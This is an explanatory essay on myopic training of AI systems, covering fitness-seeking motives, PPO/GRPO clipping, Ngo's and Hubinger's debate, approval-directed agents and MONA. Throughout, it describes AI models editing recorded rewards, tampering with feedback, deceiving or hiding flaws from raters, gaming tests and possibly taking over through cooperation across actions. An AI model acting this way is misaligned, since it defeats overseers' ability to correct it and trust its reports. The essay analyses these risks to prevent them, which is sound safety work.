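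OpenAI's *Extra Material*, part of an introduction to reinforcement learning, proves a matching result about training. If a policy gradient update credits an action with rewards that came before it, those rewards add noise but don't change the average update. Suppose the take-or-build policy builds half the time and receives a bonus of 5 before choosing. Crediting the choice with the bonus adds 2.5 to the push on h after a "build" episode and subtracts 2.5 after a "take" episode. The two are equally common, so these effects cancel on average. A reward that comes after the choice can depend on it, in which case the effects don't cancel this way.

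Discounting doesn't create conflict between the steps of an episode either. It multiplies everything from step t onwards, as valued at the first step, by the same positive number, which leaves the ranking of actions at step t unchanged. As Mallen notes, the model at each step therefore has no incentive to withhold control from the next step. But discounting can lead the model, at every step, to choose actions that lower the undiscounted total. Suppose a model can finish now for a final reward of 1, or spend ten more steps checking its work and get 1.2. At γ = 0.95, the later reward is worth 0.72 at the time of the choice. A model that maximises the undiscounted total checks its work, but a return-on-the-action seeker finishes at once, and training reinforces finishing.

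### When they come apart

The motives differ most clearly when each step is judged only by its own feedback, as in the short-sighted training method of Farquhar and colleagues.

Suppose a model writes some code and then a report on it. At step 1, clear code gets an approval of 2 and obscure code gets 1.5. At step 2, the best report on the clear code gets 1, but the obscure code allows a more impressive report that gets 3. A model that maximises total approval writes the obscure code, for 4.5 instead of 3. A return-on-the-action seeker writes the clear code, because only the first approval counts towards the return on that action. Training also favours the clear code. If the model chooses obscure code half the time, the average push on the odds of doing so is 0.25 × (1.5 − 2) = −0.125.

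Mallen suggests that developers could use this method to produce return-on-the-action seekers on purpose. They could then set the approval to zero, or close to it, on the tasks they use the model for, and inform the model of the change by telling it or training it briefly. With a single final reward, the model's actions would again work together, and it would be as useful as a model that wants reward on the episode. He thinks it might also be safer. But he cautions that the method only favours this motive over the desire for reward on the episode, and that it could produce a mixture of narrower drives instead.

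The motives can also lead to different actions if a model gains access to the rewards. Suppose an agent receives a reward after every step, and at step 5 it discovers that it can edit the recorded rewards for steps 1 to 4 before training uses them. Editing would add 10 to the episode's total but lower the reward at step 5 by 0.1. A model that wants a high total edits the record, but a return-on-the-action seeker doesn't, because the return at step 5 excludes rewards from earlier steps. If training credits each action only with the rewards recorded for that step and later ones, it will make editing at step 5 slightly less likely.

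The proof in OpenAI's introduction doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that an action cannot affect earlier rewards. The difference disappears if training credits every action with the sum of all recorded rewards, because the action at step 5 then gets credit for the extra 10.

The edit can benefit earlier actions even when it doesn't benefit the action at step 5. An action at step 3 that makes the edit possible would gain from higher recorded rewards for steps 3 and 4, but it can't ensure that the action at step 5 will raise them. Mallen describes the same problem for models that take control of their reward system, and compares it to Parfit's hitchhiker. In that puzzle, a driver rescues a stranded traveller in return for a promise of payment, but the traveller has no selfish reason to pay once safely in town. Mallen doesn't think the problem would reliably stop such models from rewarding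 their earlier actions. They would give up almost nothing by doing so at that point, so even a slight concern for those actions might be enough.

### Clipped updates

Mallen's other example is clipping, a common way of keeping updates small. It is part of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a descendant of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt instead of using a critic. Both collect responses with the current policy and may then update the policy several times on the same responses. For each token, they compare its new probability with its old one:

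ρ = π_new(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

Training then adjusts the policy to increase the smaller of ρA and clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A, where A is the advantage and "clip" replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (2026) gives 0.2 as the typical value of ε. With that value, if a token with a positive advantage had a probability of 0.50, raising its probability increases this quantity only up to 0.60. For a token that had a probability of 0.01, the limit is 0.012.

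An extremely high return may therefore reinforce an action no more than a fairly high one does. Suppose, to simplify, that any part of an advantage above 1 has no effect. A model can choose between a safe action with an advantage of 1 and a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of an advantage of 20 and a 90 per cent chance of an advantage of −0.5.

| Action | Average advantage | Average after the cap |
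|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 1 |
| Gamble | 1.55 | −0.35 |

A return-on-the-action seeker gambles, but training with clipping favours playing safe. Mallen originally suggested that clipping might favour return-on-the-action seekers over models that want reward on the episode. In a footnote he adds that it might favour a third motive, a direct desire for influence on the model's later behaviour. A policy with that motive would not care about return beyond the amount that increases its influence. He also thinks it quite plausible that the model would still want return but stop caring about amounts above a certain size.

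Clipping also affects the tokens of a single response differently. In GRPO they all share one advantage, but *ARLArena* (2026), a study of training methods for language-model agents, notes that GRPO clips each token separately and stops updating any token that has gone past the limit. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent and a response has an advantage of +1. A token whose probability has risen by 10 per cent still gets an update, while one whose probability has risen by 25 per cent does not. *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* (2025) points out more generally that tokens in one response can get updates of different sizes simply because their probability ratios differ, regardless of how much each contributed to the reward.

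This doesn't show that clipping produces selfish actions, because both tokens still do best when the response gets a high reward. They differ only in how much they gain from it. A real conflict requires a case like the gamble above, where the cap changes which action is best. According to *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO*, the usual clipping rule doesn't limit the update for a token that has a negative advantage and has become more likely. Some penalties can therefore grow where the matching gains would stop, which may give a further reason to avoid gambles.

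How much clipping matters depends on the set-up. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points out that when the old and new policies are identical, every ratio is 1 and clipping changes nothing, so a developer can switch it on without its ever taking effect. *ARLArena* describes a variant called CISPO that limits each token's weight but still updates on tokens past the limit. *Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) clips whole responses instead of tokens, to match a reward given to the whole response, so all the tokens in a response stop being updated together. Clipping is therefore weaker support for a per-action motive than separate approval, which is designed to reward each action on its own.

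The argument for expecting a desire for return rather than reward also favours motives still closer to selection. GRPO reinforces a response according to how its reward compares with the average for responses to the same prompt. Suppose four responses get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The average is 0.5, so each successful response has an advantage of 0.5, before any rescaling. If the first could somehow make the second fail, the average would fall to 0.25 and the first response's advantage would rise to 0.75. Mallen lists a desire to do better than rival attempts as another possible fitness-seeking motive. If closeness to selection were all that mattered, we should expect this motive, or a direct desire for influence, ahead of a desire for return.

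### How plausible the motive is

A return-on-the-action seeker doesn't have to calculate the return on every action. Mallen says that it can cache most of the reasoning, relying on habits that have led to high returns before. A coding agent might run the tests before it hands in its work without predicting how this will affect its return. It would still be a return-on-the-action seeker if its behaviour in new situations tended to follow the return. Caching reduces the computation the motive requires, but also makes the motive harder to distinguish from a collection of good habits.

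Mallen finds the motive somewhat less plausible if each action is a single token, because of limits on computation. A language model produces each token with one pass through its network, which leaves little computation for working out the token's consequences. If an action is a whole turn, the model can write pages of reasoning first. The motive is therefore somewhat more plausible in an agent that takes 64 long turns than in a model that chooses 20,000 individual tokens.

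Mallen describes these motives as idealised cases and expects real models to have blurred mixtures of them. He also thinks it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. One reason is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell a model during training that it may exploit flaws in the reward. A model that simply follows instructions can then earn nearly as much reward as a fitness-seeker.

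Some evidence supports the wider family of fitness-seeking motives. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, a later essay by Mallen, notes that current models write code that passes specific tests without solving the problem, train on test data and play down flaws in their work. He considers this behaviour still somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. It could come from wanting reward on the episode, wanting return on the action, or some mixtures of narrower drives. Telling these motives apart would take tests in which they lead to different actions.

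The same essay also describes how a per-action motive might serve very distant outcomes. Developers may eventually train models continuously on their real work and grade each action by its estimated contribution to the whole project's success. Mallen thinks a model could then treat the entire project as its current task, so its actions would no longer be selfish. The estimates would be hard to get right because developers have few complete projects on which to train the estimator. Mallen also suggests that developers might chain short-term forecasts of a long-term result, each predicting the next, so that a model interested only in quick feedback would work towards something years away.

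## The view that a policy maximising a forecast of the future is not myopic

A forecast-maximising policy may survive training on long tasks, but some researchers deny that it is short-sighted. They argue that a good score for the present action already reflects the future, so a policy that pursues such scores has to take the future into account. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made the most detailed case for this view in 2020, while arguing against the hope that scoring each step separately would make AI systems safer.

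### Ngo's argument

Ngo considers a model trained with γ = 0. To do anything useful over many steps, the model needs each action's score to reflect how much the action will help later, as the non-myopic approval of Farquhar and colleagues does. Ngo calls the rule that assigns these scores an approval function, M(s, a).

The ideal approval function is the optimal action value q*, the expected return from an action if the policy acts optimally afterwards. Ngo compares a model trained in the ordinary way on some reward with a model trained at γ = 0 on the q* of that reward. Both models benefit from working out how to reach states with high reward, since the second model needs to do this to tell which action has the highest q*, just as the first does to earn reward. There is therefore no reason to expect per-step feedback of this kind to produce a model that ignores the future when it thinks.

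One of Ngo's examples is a robot that collects berries. If it gets a reward for every berry, it has reason to acquire whatever will help it collect more. The same is true if it instead gets approval for actions that an overseer expects to lead to more berries, as long as the overseer predicts correctly.

In another example, a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time and gets a score for each paragraph. Its plan for the book includes propaganda in favour of AI. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the overseer has to predict the rest of the book, and the propaganda in that prediction may sway the overseer. If so, the first paragraph gets a higher score, which reinforces the planning that produced it. An overseer who made a vaguer prediction might not encounter the propaganda. But Ngo doubts that such an overseer could train a model to build a rocket, since the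 overseer would have to approve particular nuts and bolts months before anybody needs them.

The argument is most convincing when the model must act in situations it has never met. In Sutton and Barto's grid of 25 cells, a policy could store the value of every cell and look it up instead of calculating it. A coding agent in an unfamiliar project has no stored values to look up, so it needs some way to estimate what its actions will lead to.

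A policy can think about the future without caring about it. A carpenter who wants good marks from a foreman may think hard about whether a house will stand, solely to predict what the foreman will write. Ngo describes myopic thinking as not making decisions directly on the basis of their long-term consequences, and says nobody has specified the idea well. The carpenter could still count as myopic under that description. Ngo argues that ordinary training could produce this kind of thinking at least as well as per-step training.

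### Turning approval into reward

Ngo also gives a formula that converts any approval function into an ordinary reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ · max M(s′, a′)

This is the Bellman optimality equation with M in place of q*, solved for the reward. Subtracting the best approval available in the next state leaves the part of the approval that is due to the action itself.

In the take-or-build task with q = 0.9 and γ = 1, the ideal approvals at step 1 are 2.7 for building and 1 for taking. The only action at step 2 has an approval of 2.7. The formula therefore gives building a reward of 2.7 − 2.7 = 0. Taking ends the episode, so there is nothing to subtract, and its reward is 1. Both match the task's original rewards. At step 2 the formula gives 2.7, the average of the original reward.

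The formula works because adding γ · max M(s′, a′) back to the reward gives M(s, a), so M satisfies the Bellman equation for that reward. *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper on how rewards shape language models, completes the proof for γ below 1, averaging over possible next states. Suppose two different functions satisfied the equation. Applying its right-hand side to both would shrink the largest gap between them to at most γ times its size, but it would also leave both functions unchanged, so the gap must be zero. M is therefore the only solution, so it is the q* of the recovered reward.

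When episodes have a fixed end, a similar argument works at γ = 1, working backwards from the last step. *From r to Q∗* (2024) applies it to language models, where the text so far and the next token determine the next state. It proves that there is a one-to-one correspondence between reward functions and sets of optimal action values in this setting.

So a policy that picks the action with the highest approval at every step is also an optimal far-sighted policy for the recovered reward.

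### What the equivalence leaves open

Two kinds of feedback can have the same optimal policy but push a model in opposite directions during training. Suppose that at step 2 of the take-or-build task, the policy can either finish the house, worth 2.7 on average, or abandon it and get nothing. At first the policy builds one time in ten, and finishes one in five of the houses it starts. The approvals at step 1 are still 2.7 for building and 1 for taking, because q* is calculated as if the best choice will be made later. The recovered rewards are still 0 for building and 1 for taking.

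With training on approvals at γ = 0, the average push on the odds of building is 0.1 × 0.9 × (2.7 − 1) = +0.153. With training on the recovered rewards at γ = 1, building gets credit for only 0.2 × 2.7 = 0.54, so the average push is 0.1 × 0.9 × (0.54 − 1) = −0.041.

Ngo accepts that training on approvals would do better than training on rewards converted from them, because the conversion discards the overseer's work in identifying which early actions led to later rewards, and the model would have to learn this again. Ngo's argument for ordinary training is that the overseer can see how things turn out before giving a reward.

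The conversion doesn't preserve the size of mistakes either. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives how changes in the reward affect action values. An error of up to 0.1 in the reward at each step can change an action's value by up to 0.1/(1 − γ), which is 2 when γ = 0.95. The formula for recovering the reward combines only two approvals, so errors of up to 0.1 in each change the result by less than 0.2. Rohin Shah's defence of approval feedback relies on a related asymmetry between small mistakes in rewards and small mistakes in approvals.

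Ngo limits the equivalence to training that the model cannot influence. Suppose an action at step 1 lets the model raise its feedback at steps 2 to 10. Ordinary training credits step 1 with the increase, while training at γ = 0 does not. In 2020 Ngo thought this would rarely matter, because a model was unlikely to find such an action by accident if developers took basic precautions, and a model that did tamper with its feedback would probably have already wanted to.

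Generalisation is perhaps the most important gap. The best action is the same for both models wherever the approvals are ideal, but a trained model will meet situations where the overseer is wrong or absent. If the foreman starts giving marks for neat handwriting, a carpenter who wants marks will practise handwriting, and one who wants houses to stand will not. The equivalence only describes the best policy for a given set of approvals, so we can't use it to predict what a model will pursue when the approvals change.

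### Imitating a far-sighted agent

In the discussion that followed, Abram Demski drew a broader conclusion from the example of a model trained to imitate a Q-learner one step at a time. Q-learning is a standard far-sighted method that keeps an estimate of each action's value and repeatedly moves it towards the reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. The imitator gets feedback only on the present step, but Demski saw no significant difference between training it this way and Q-learning itself. He therefore doubted that a notion of myopia that includes the imitator would be very useful.

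Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, wanted such a notion because he hoped to train models to imitate HCH, an idealised process in which a human answers questions with help from copies of the same process. HCH's answers could show great foresight, but the model would be scored only on how closely it matched them.

Hubinger agreed that training a model step by step on a Q-learner's values is no different from Q-learning, but argued that the resulting models could still differ internally. A model that aims to match a Q-learner will copy its quirks, unlike one that aims for the reward.

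In the take-or-build task, suppose a Q-learner encountered a few house collapses on clay and still estimates the value of building there at 0.8, although the true value is 2.7. On clay, an imitator takes instead of building because the Q-learner does. A model that pursues the reward and correctly predicts that clay is safe builds. A forecast-maximising policy takes if it gets its scores from the Q-learner, but builds if it uses its own best forecast. Even when the forecasts are the same, it can differ from an imitator, which would copy the random actions Q-learners often try, while a maximiser would avoid them.

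Hubinger also worried that a model minimising its imitation error over many episodes might give simple answers now to make later ones easier to imitate. *Open Problems with Myopia*, which Hubinger wrote with Mark Xu, describes a model that hands a human a simple plan because the human will be easier to imitate while carrying it out. A model that cares only about matching the present answer has no reason to do this.

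Another participant suggested that the real disagreement was about what training would produce. Demski and Ngo could accept that a model with myopic thinking would have advantages and still doubt that per-step training was likely to produce one. Hubinger's distinction shows only that such a model is possible. If the Q-learner shows no quirks in training, the feedback can't favour an imitator over a model that pursues the reward.

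### Rival definitions of myopia

Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "myopic training". Hubinger listed three conflicting definitions that people in the discussion had in mind, and these definitions classify forecast-maximising policies differently.

Under Ngo's definition, the simplest, training is myopic if γ = 0. A forecast-maximising policy trained on an overseer's approvals at γ = 0 therefore comes from myopic training. Ordinary actor-critic training, which is not myopic, could produce the same policy.

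A stricter definition also requires that training not encourage the policy to cooperate with itself at other steps. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests for this. At each step, an agent can cooperate or defect. Compared with defecting, cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 at that step and raises it by 1 at the next. An agent that always cooperates gets 0 per step, while one that always defects gets −0.5.

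Setting γ = 0 made agents defect under plain policy gradient training, but Q-learning with γ = 0 led to cooperation 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three out of five runs. Krueger and colleagues explain that Q-learning estimates each action's average reward, and that an agent cooperating now was probably cooperating one step earlier. Its estimate for cooperating therefore includes some of the benefit from the earlier step. Population-based training, which trains many agents and replaces the worst performers with copies of the best, also often produced cooperation.

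Reasoning could also lead an agent to cooperate. Xu and Hubinger illustrate this with their earlier example of a button that gives an agent 1 now and takes 10 from its successor. Each agent ends up with −9 if they all press it and 0 if none do. An agent that cares only about its own reward might still not press it if it expects its predecessor to have reasoned the same way.

A forecast-maximising policy cooperates in the test by Krueger and colleagues whenever its forecast gives the next reward a weight above 0.5. With a weight of 1, cooperating scores 0.5 more than defecting. By the stricter definition, training that rewards this policy is not myopic. But cooperating does not lower the policy's present score, and the policy would not lower that score to raise the next one. If the test used these scores as payoffs, the policy would defect and so pass.

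Demski's *IID vs Myopia* also leaves open what counts as the reward. It calls an agent absolutely myopic if each decision gives full weight to the reward at its own step and none to the reward at any other step. A policy that maximises a forecast of the future meets this definition if the forecast score counts as the reward, but not if the reward is the one the task gives.

Under the remaining definition on Hubinger's list, training is myopic if no human looks at the model's output during evaluation. Hubinger took the idea from the counterfactual oracle in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017). This question-answering system chooses each answer as if nobody would read it, so it has no incentive to manipulate its readers. Imitation can meet this definition, because a program can measure the distance between the model's answer and one that a human wrote separately. Training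 on a human overseer's approval does not qualify, since the overseer has to see the model's action.

| Definition of myopic training | Human overseer's forecasts, γ = 0 | Critic's forecasts, γ above 0 |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | Myopic | Not myopic |
| γ = 0 and no encouragement to cooperate with other steps | Myopic only if the payoffs are scores | Not myopic |
| No human sees the output | Not myopic | Myopic |

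The top and bottom rows differ in both columns. A participant in the discussion objected that the bottom definition would make most deep reinforcement learning myopic, since programs usually calculate the rewards. Hubinger largely accepted this. A claim that a forecast-maximising policy is or isn't myopic therefore means little until we know which definition the speaker is using.

All three definitions also describe training, and Hubinger cared more about what the model aims at. In the comments on *IID vs Myopia*, he proposed that a myopic model should have a goal about its output rather than the state of the world. Demski replied that scoring each output by its expected results turns any goal about the world into a goal about outputs. Hubinger then narrowed the proposal to goals that do not depend on the output's consequences. By that standard, a policy that scores its actions by forecasting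 their results is not myopic.

### Descriptions that fit every policy

The narrower standard matters because looser ones apply to every policy. Xu and Hubinger point out that any sequence of actions fits some per-step utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does in each state and 0 to everything else.

Ngo's formula turns this into a long-run reward. In a task that never ends, the policy's usual action gets 1 − γ and every other action gets −γ, or 0.1 and −0.9 when γ = 0.9. A trading program that always buys the first share in alphabetical order therefore perfectly maximises one function at each step and another over the long run, and we can't learn how the program works from either description.

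One commenter objected to Ngo by imagining that every action is given a fixed, random approval. The formula still produces a reward for which the resulting policy is optimal, but nobody would expect random choices to show long-term planning or power-seeking. The commenter concluded that any argument about approval has to use facts about how the overseer arrives at that approval.

*LC-ERD* (2026) applies a version of the same rearrangement to language models. It treats the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens as a softened kind of optimal action value, and derives a reward from them. The conversion works for a bad predictor as well as a good one, so it can't show that a model pursues that reward.

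However, forecasts are a special case of approval. When the approvals in the take-or-build task are accurate forecasts, the formula returns the task's own rewards, so building earns nothing until its result is rewarded at step 2. Suppose instead that an overseer likes the sound of hammering and gives building an approval of 5. The formula then gives building an immediate reward of 5 − 2.7 = 2.3, which is for the act itself. This difference is some reason to call a forecast-maximising policy far-sighted, and it doesn't apply to every policy.

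Carlsmith gives a more realistic example in *Two concepts of an “episode”*. A company wants a model to maximise the company's long-term profit, so it immediately rewards the model for actions that look likely to increase it. The model might learn to pursue the immediate reward. But if the company judges actions well enough, the policy that gets the most reward might be one that really aims at long-term profit. Such a policy could have a small advantage over one that pursues good assessments because, as Carlsmith notes, it wouldn't waste time thinking about its supervisor.

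When the long-term goal earns more reward in this way, Carlsmith finds it natural to say that training directly pressures the model towards it. But the pressure may be imprecise. The company might foresee that a plan will probably succeed in three years but not that it will harm other people along the way. A reward based on the actual results could penalise the harm, while one based on the forecast would reward several different long-term goals equally.

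### Whether a myopic solver can solve a long-term problem

A stronger claim is that no myopic system could do difficult long-term work. In the comments on *A positive case for how we might succeed at prosaic AI alignment* (2021), which Hubinger published under the name evhub, the researcher John Wentworth wrote that "you can't solve a nontrivial nonmyopic problem with a myopic solver."

The sentence is Wentworth's account of a claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky's own example was an AI that designs a system of tiny machines to act on the world for hours or days. He argued that it doesn't matter whether the parts that produce the design are short-sighted, just as it doesn't matter that transistors don't model the future. He said the far-sightedness is in "the actual work and actual problem being solved by the system". He also endorsed a commenter's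 summary that if a plan succeeds in having specifically chosen distant consequences, the AI must have reasoned about distant consequences.

Hubinger agreed that the design would require such reasoning, but answered that the model could reason about distant consequences to produce the action HCH would, without aiming at those consequences. The foresight would then be part of the target the model is trying to match. Wentworth expected Yudkowsky to reply that this only moves the problem, because HCH, or whatever replaced it, would now be either dangerous or not capable enough.

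Carlsmith gives another answer, using an example where the target is a human's judgement. Suppose you don't know how to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year, but you can recognise good next steps when you see them. You ask an AI to propose steps. It cares only about the reward you give it immediately after each one, and it can't seize control of the rewards. Its best strategy may be to propose steps that lead to the money. Carlsmith accepts that such an AI optimises to some extent for long-term results, but points out that its final goal is still the immediate reward. He suggests thinking of it as a succession of agents, each with a very short horizon.

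This example is a fair reply to the claim that a solver with a short-term goal can't do long-term work. It depends on the human recognising good steps, and Carlsmith concedes that this may not be possible on the hardest tasks. It doesn't answer Yudkowsky's point about reasoning, because the AI in the example has to think about next year to propose good steps today.

Both sides expect a capable forecast-maximising policy to reason about the distant future, but they disagree about whether its aim can stay short-term in a way that makes any difference. A commenter called dxu asked Hubinger in what sense such a model would still be myopic. Hubinger replied that it would not deceive its overseers, and that this was the only sense that mattered.

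## The view that such a policy is still myopic in the way that matters for safety

Hubinger's reply to dxu was about what a policy has a reason to bring about, not how far ahead it thinks. Other researchers who hope to make AI systems safer through short-sighted training make the same distinction. They accept that the score a forecast-maximising policy pursues may contain a lot of information about the future, but they argue that the policy cares only about its current score, so it has no reason to influence later events to raise later scores.

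Suppose the carpenter who works for marks could spend an hour today bending the foreman's ruler so that crooked walls will look straight for the rest of the job. This would lower today's mark by 0.5, because less work would get done, and raise each of the next nine marks by 1. A carpenter who wants the highest total would bend the ruler and gain 8.5, while one who wants only today's mark would leave it alone, even though that mark depends on a forecast of the finished house. The two can choose differently even if they know the same things about the future.

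### Approval-directed agents

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed building AI systems on this principle in 2014. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, he describes a human, Hugh, who oversees an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano advises Hugh to give higher ratings to actions that Hugh expects to have better consequences. If Hugh does so, Arthur is a forecast-maximising policy.

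The quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by the less able of Arthur and Hugh. When Arthur plays chess, it makes the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even if Hugh is wrong. Christiano thinks this is less of a handicap than it seems, because Hugh's ratings are mostly hypothetical. Arthur can estimate how Hugh would rate a decision after several hours of work with powerful computers and many assistants, even if Hugh isn't rating anything at the time.

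In return, Christiano expects mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur does half-hearted work, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, would have a reason to hide the problem and work against its users.

But a badly chosen rating scale can still be dangerous, as another of Christiano's examples shows. Arthur is considering driving across a bridge that it thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, and it believes Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and all others 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives. If Hugh would instead give a rating of −1,000 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, the expected rating is about −9, and Arthur finds another route.

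*Act based approval directed agents for IDA skeptics*, an essay that builds on earlier work by Demski, attributes the safety benefit to having a human judge a plan before it can affect them. An agent that wants a high rating from a human may get it by manipulating the human. But if the agent's plan is judged by the human as they are now, a plan to brainwash them scores badly, even though the brainwashed human would approve. The essay compares this to a man who takes pride in his honesty because somebody he admires values honesty. He would not trick that person into thinking him honest, even if he were sure to succeed, because he can imagine their reaction to the plan while he considers it.

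The essay describes two obstacles to building such an agent. An AI system would consider far more plans than people could check, so it would need a model trained to predict the human's judgements, and those predictions might be wrong. The model would also know little more than the human does, and could not judge a plan that relied on concepts the human did not know.

### Feedback that already looks ahead

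Some earlier learning programs worked much the same way, though not for safety reasons. *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* (Knox and Stone, 2014) describes TAMER, a method Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A person watches a program act and rewards or punishes what it does. TAMER learns to predict this feedback for each state and action, and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback. It uses γ = 0, on the assumption that the trainer has already judged how good the action is in the long run. If so, adding up later feedback would count the future twice.

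Other projects that trained programs on human feedback also discounted future feedback heavily. Knox and Stone list discount factors of 0.7, 0.75 and 0.9, whereas researchers who write the reward function themselves rarely go below 0.9. One project used 0.99 but ran 200 steps a second, so feedback one second away counted for only 13 per cent of its value.

Knox and Stone found a practical reason for this pattern, which is that people tend to give more praise than criticism. Suppose a trainer gives 1 for every move towards a goal and −0.5 for every move away, and the episode ends at the goal. When the program is one move from the goal, stepping in earns 1. Stepping back and forth for ever is worth

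(γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²)

This is −0.5 at γ = 0, so the program steps in. At γ = 0.99 it is about 24.6, and the program never finishes. In an experiment with a 30-cell maze, 86.6 per cent of trainers gave feedback that created such loops. The programs did best at low γ and much worse as γ approached 1.

The trouble came partly from ending the episode at the goal. When the researchers instead sent the program back to the start each time it reached the goal, performance was generally high for all values of γ below 1. A high γ even had an advantage, because the trainer could then use feedback to show the program where the goal was. At γ = 0, the trainer has to micromanage, using feedback to show the program what to do in each state.

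### Control incentives

Farquhar and colleagues turned the idea into a training method designed for safety, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA). Its objective is the immediate reward plus an overseer's approval, with γ = 0. MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a policy gets a high return from an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps to work, such as bending the ruler and then building crooked walls.

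Farquhar and colleagues write in a blog post about MONA that all the foresight comes from the overseer, so training rewards a plan only if its steps make sense to the overseer. In ordinary training, foresight comes from later rewards, so the policy can discover strategies that no human understands. A policy trained with MONA might still work faster than people can, or think of a new plan and explain to them why it would succeed.

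They state the safety benefit precisely using the concept of an instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021). An agent has this incentive over a variable if it can influence its own utility, the quantity it maximises, through that variable. To test for this, we keep the agent's decision fixed but give the variable the value it would have had under a different decision. If the utility changes, the agent may have a reason to control the variable.

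Everitt and colleagues give the example of a program that recommends posts to maximise clicks. Suppose a user clicks on a neutral post 10 per cent of the time, but would click on it 14 per cent of the time if a political post had changed their opinions. The program then has an incentive to influence the user's opinions, called a control incentive. If its designers instead reward it for something the user's opinions cannot affect, the incentive disappears. The posts may still change those opinions, but the change does not increase the program's reward.

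One can also do the test with a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. A control incentive is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision, through the variable, to the utility, a rule Farquhar and colleagues use to prove their main theorem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the action at step i affects the state at that step, which affects the next state, and so on to the end of the episode. Every state affects a reward that counts, so the agent has a control incentive over the present state and reward and all later ones. Under MONA, only the reward and approval at step i count, so the agent has a control incentive over the present state, reward and approval, but not over later states and rewards.

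The theorem assumes that later events cannot affect the approval. If the foreman waits to see how the house turns out before grading today's work, the grade again depends on later states. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) notes that the method's guarantees may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes, and that at the extreme the method becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

Whether such a policy is safe also depends on what its score predicts. A critic trained on past jobs might predict high marks after a carpenter bends the ruler, and so give the bending a high score straight away. A policy that maximised this score would bend the ruler for today's score alone. By the formal definition it would have no control incentive over later marks, but it would behave as if it had one. The absence of such an incentive is therefore reassuring only if the critic doesn't give tampering high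 scores.

The theorem describes an agent that maximises its training objective, but a trained model may have different goals. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that a model might reason about its own goals and take a single action that commits its later steps to a harmful plan. Training would not reward this, but a model that performs well in other ways might also tend to reason this way. In their experiments, MONA prevented multi-step reward hacking that ordinary training produced, though this doesn't show what goals the trained models had.

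### Misleading the approver now

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA leaves an incentive to influence the current approval, for instance by convincing a human rater that an action will turn out well. The policy has no incentive to tamper with its evaluation for the sake of later reward, but it still has a strong incentive to hide flaws from the rater judging its current action.

Proponents of this view consider this progress because they assume that single actions are easier to judge than long plans and that reward hacks within one step are usually less dangerous. A single action offers fewer ways to tamper with sensors or evaluations. The early actions in a long plan can lead to situations that no human has seen before, where ratings are least reliable.

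Both assumptions depend on the size of the step. An agent whose step is a whole turn can write and run a long program before anyone rates what it did. Farquhar and colleagues advise developers to keep each step well below the size at which it could do unacceptable harm by itself, and admit that this may be a severe restriction for systems far more capable than people.

Christiano suggests reducing an agent's incentive to deceive by having it choose each step of its reasoning, as well as its actions, because Hugh would approve of it. An agent that simply maximises Hugh's ratings may look for actions that he wrongly rates highly. If the agent also chose its reasoning steps for his approval, it would not look for his mistakes. But Christiano doesn't know whether anyone can build a capable agent without internal goal-directed reasoning, and calls this probably the most important question for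 further work.

In an essay for Redwood Research, Mallen conjectures that a return-on-the-action seeker might be less dangerous than a model that wants reward on the whole episode, because taking over the world in a single action would be nearly impossible. He doesn't find this very reassuring, since the model might still take over through cooperation across its separate actions.

### Small mistakes in approval and reward

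Rohin Shah, who later developed MONA with Farquhar and colleagues, defended approval feedback against Ngo's criticisms in 2020. Shah agreed that myopic training was unlikely to produce myopic cognition, but argued that small errors in approval are unlikely to make a catastrophic policy score best, whereas small errors in a reward can. Many simple rewards give a capable agent a reason to acquire power and resources, but approval does so only if the overseer thinks acquiring them is right.

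In the comments on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues, Shah describes an agent booking a restaurant table. An inattentive overseer approves when the agent clicks the menu instead of the booking page. At the next step the overseer approves of going back, and then of clicking the right link. The agent wastes a little time, but the mistake does not lead it to pursue anything harmful.

The size of the errors alone is not enough to support Shah's claim. If every approval were wrong by up to 0.1, a policy could choose an action 0.2 worse than the best one at every step. With γ = 0.95, these losses could add up to 0.2/(1 − 0.95) = 4. Errors of up to 0.1 in every reward allow the same worst-case loss.

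The difference appears when a mistake is large but affects only one place. Suppose a cleaning robot earns 1 for each step of useful work, and a software fault gives it a single reward of 100 for entering a storeroom ten steps away. With γ = 0.95, the storeroom reward has a discounted value of about 60 at the start, compared with 20 for cleaning indefinitely, so a robot that maximises its return will head there. Now suppose the robot maximises approval instead, and the only wrong approval is 100 for entering the storeroom. It has no reason to walk towards the storeroom, and goes in only if its work happens to bring it to the door.

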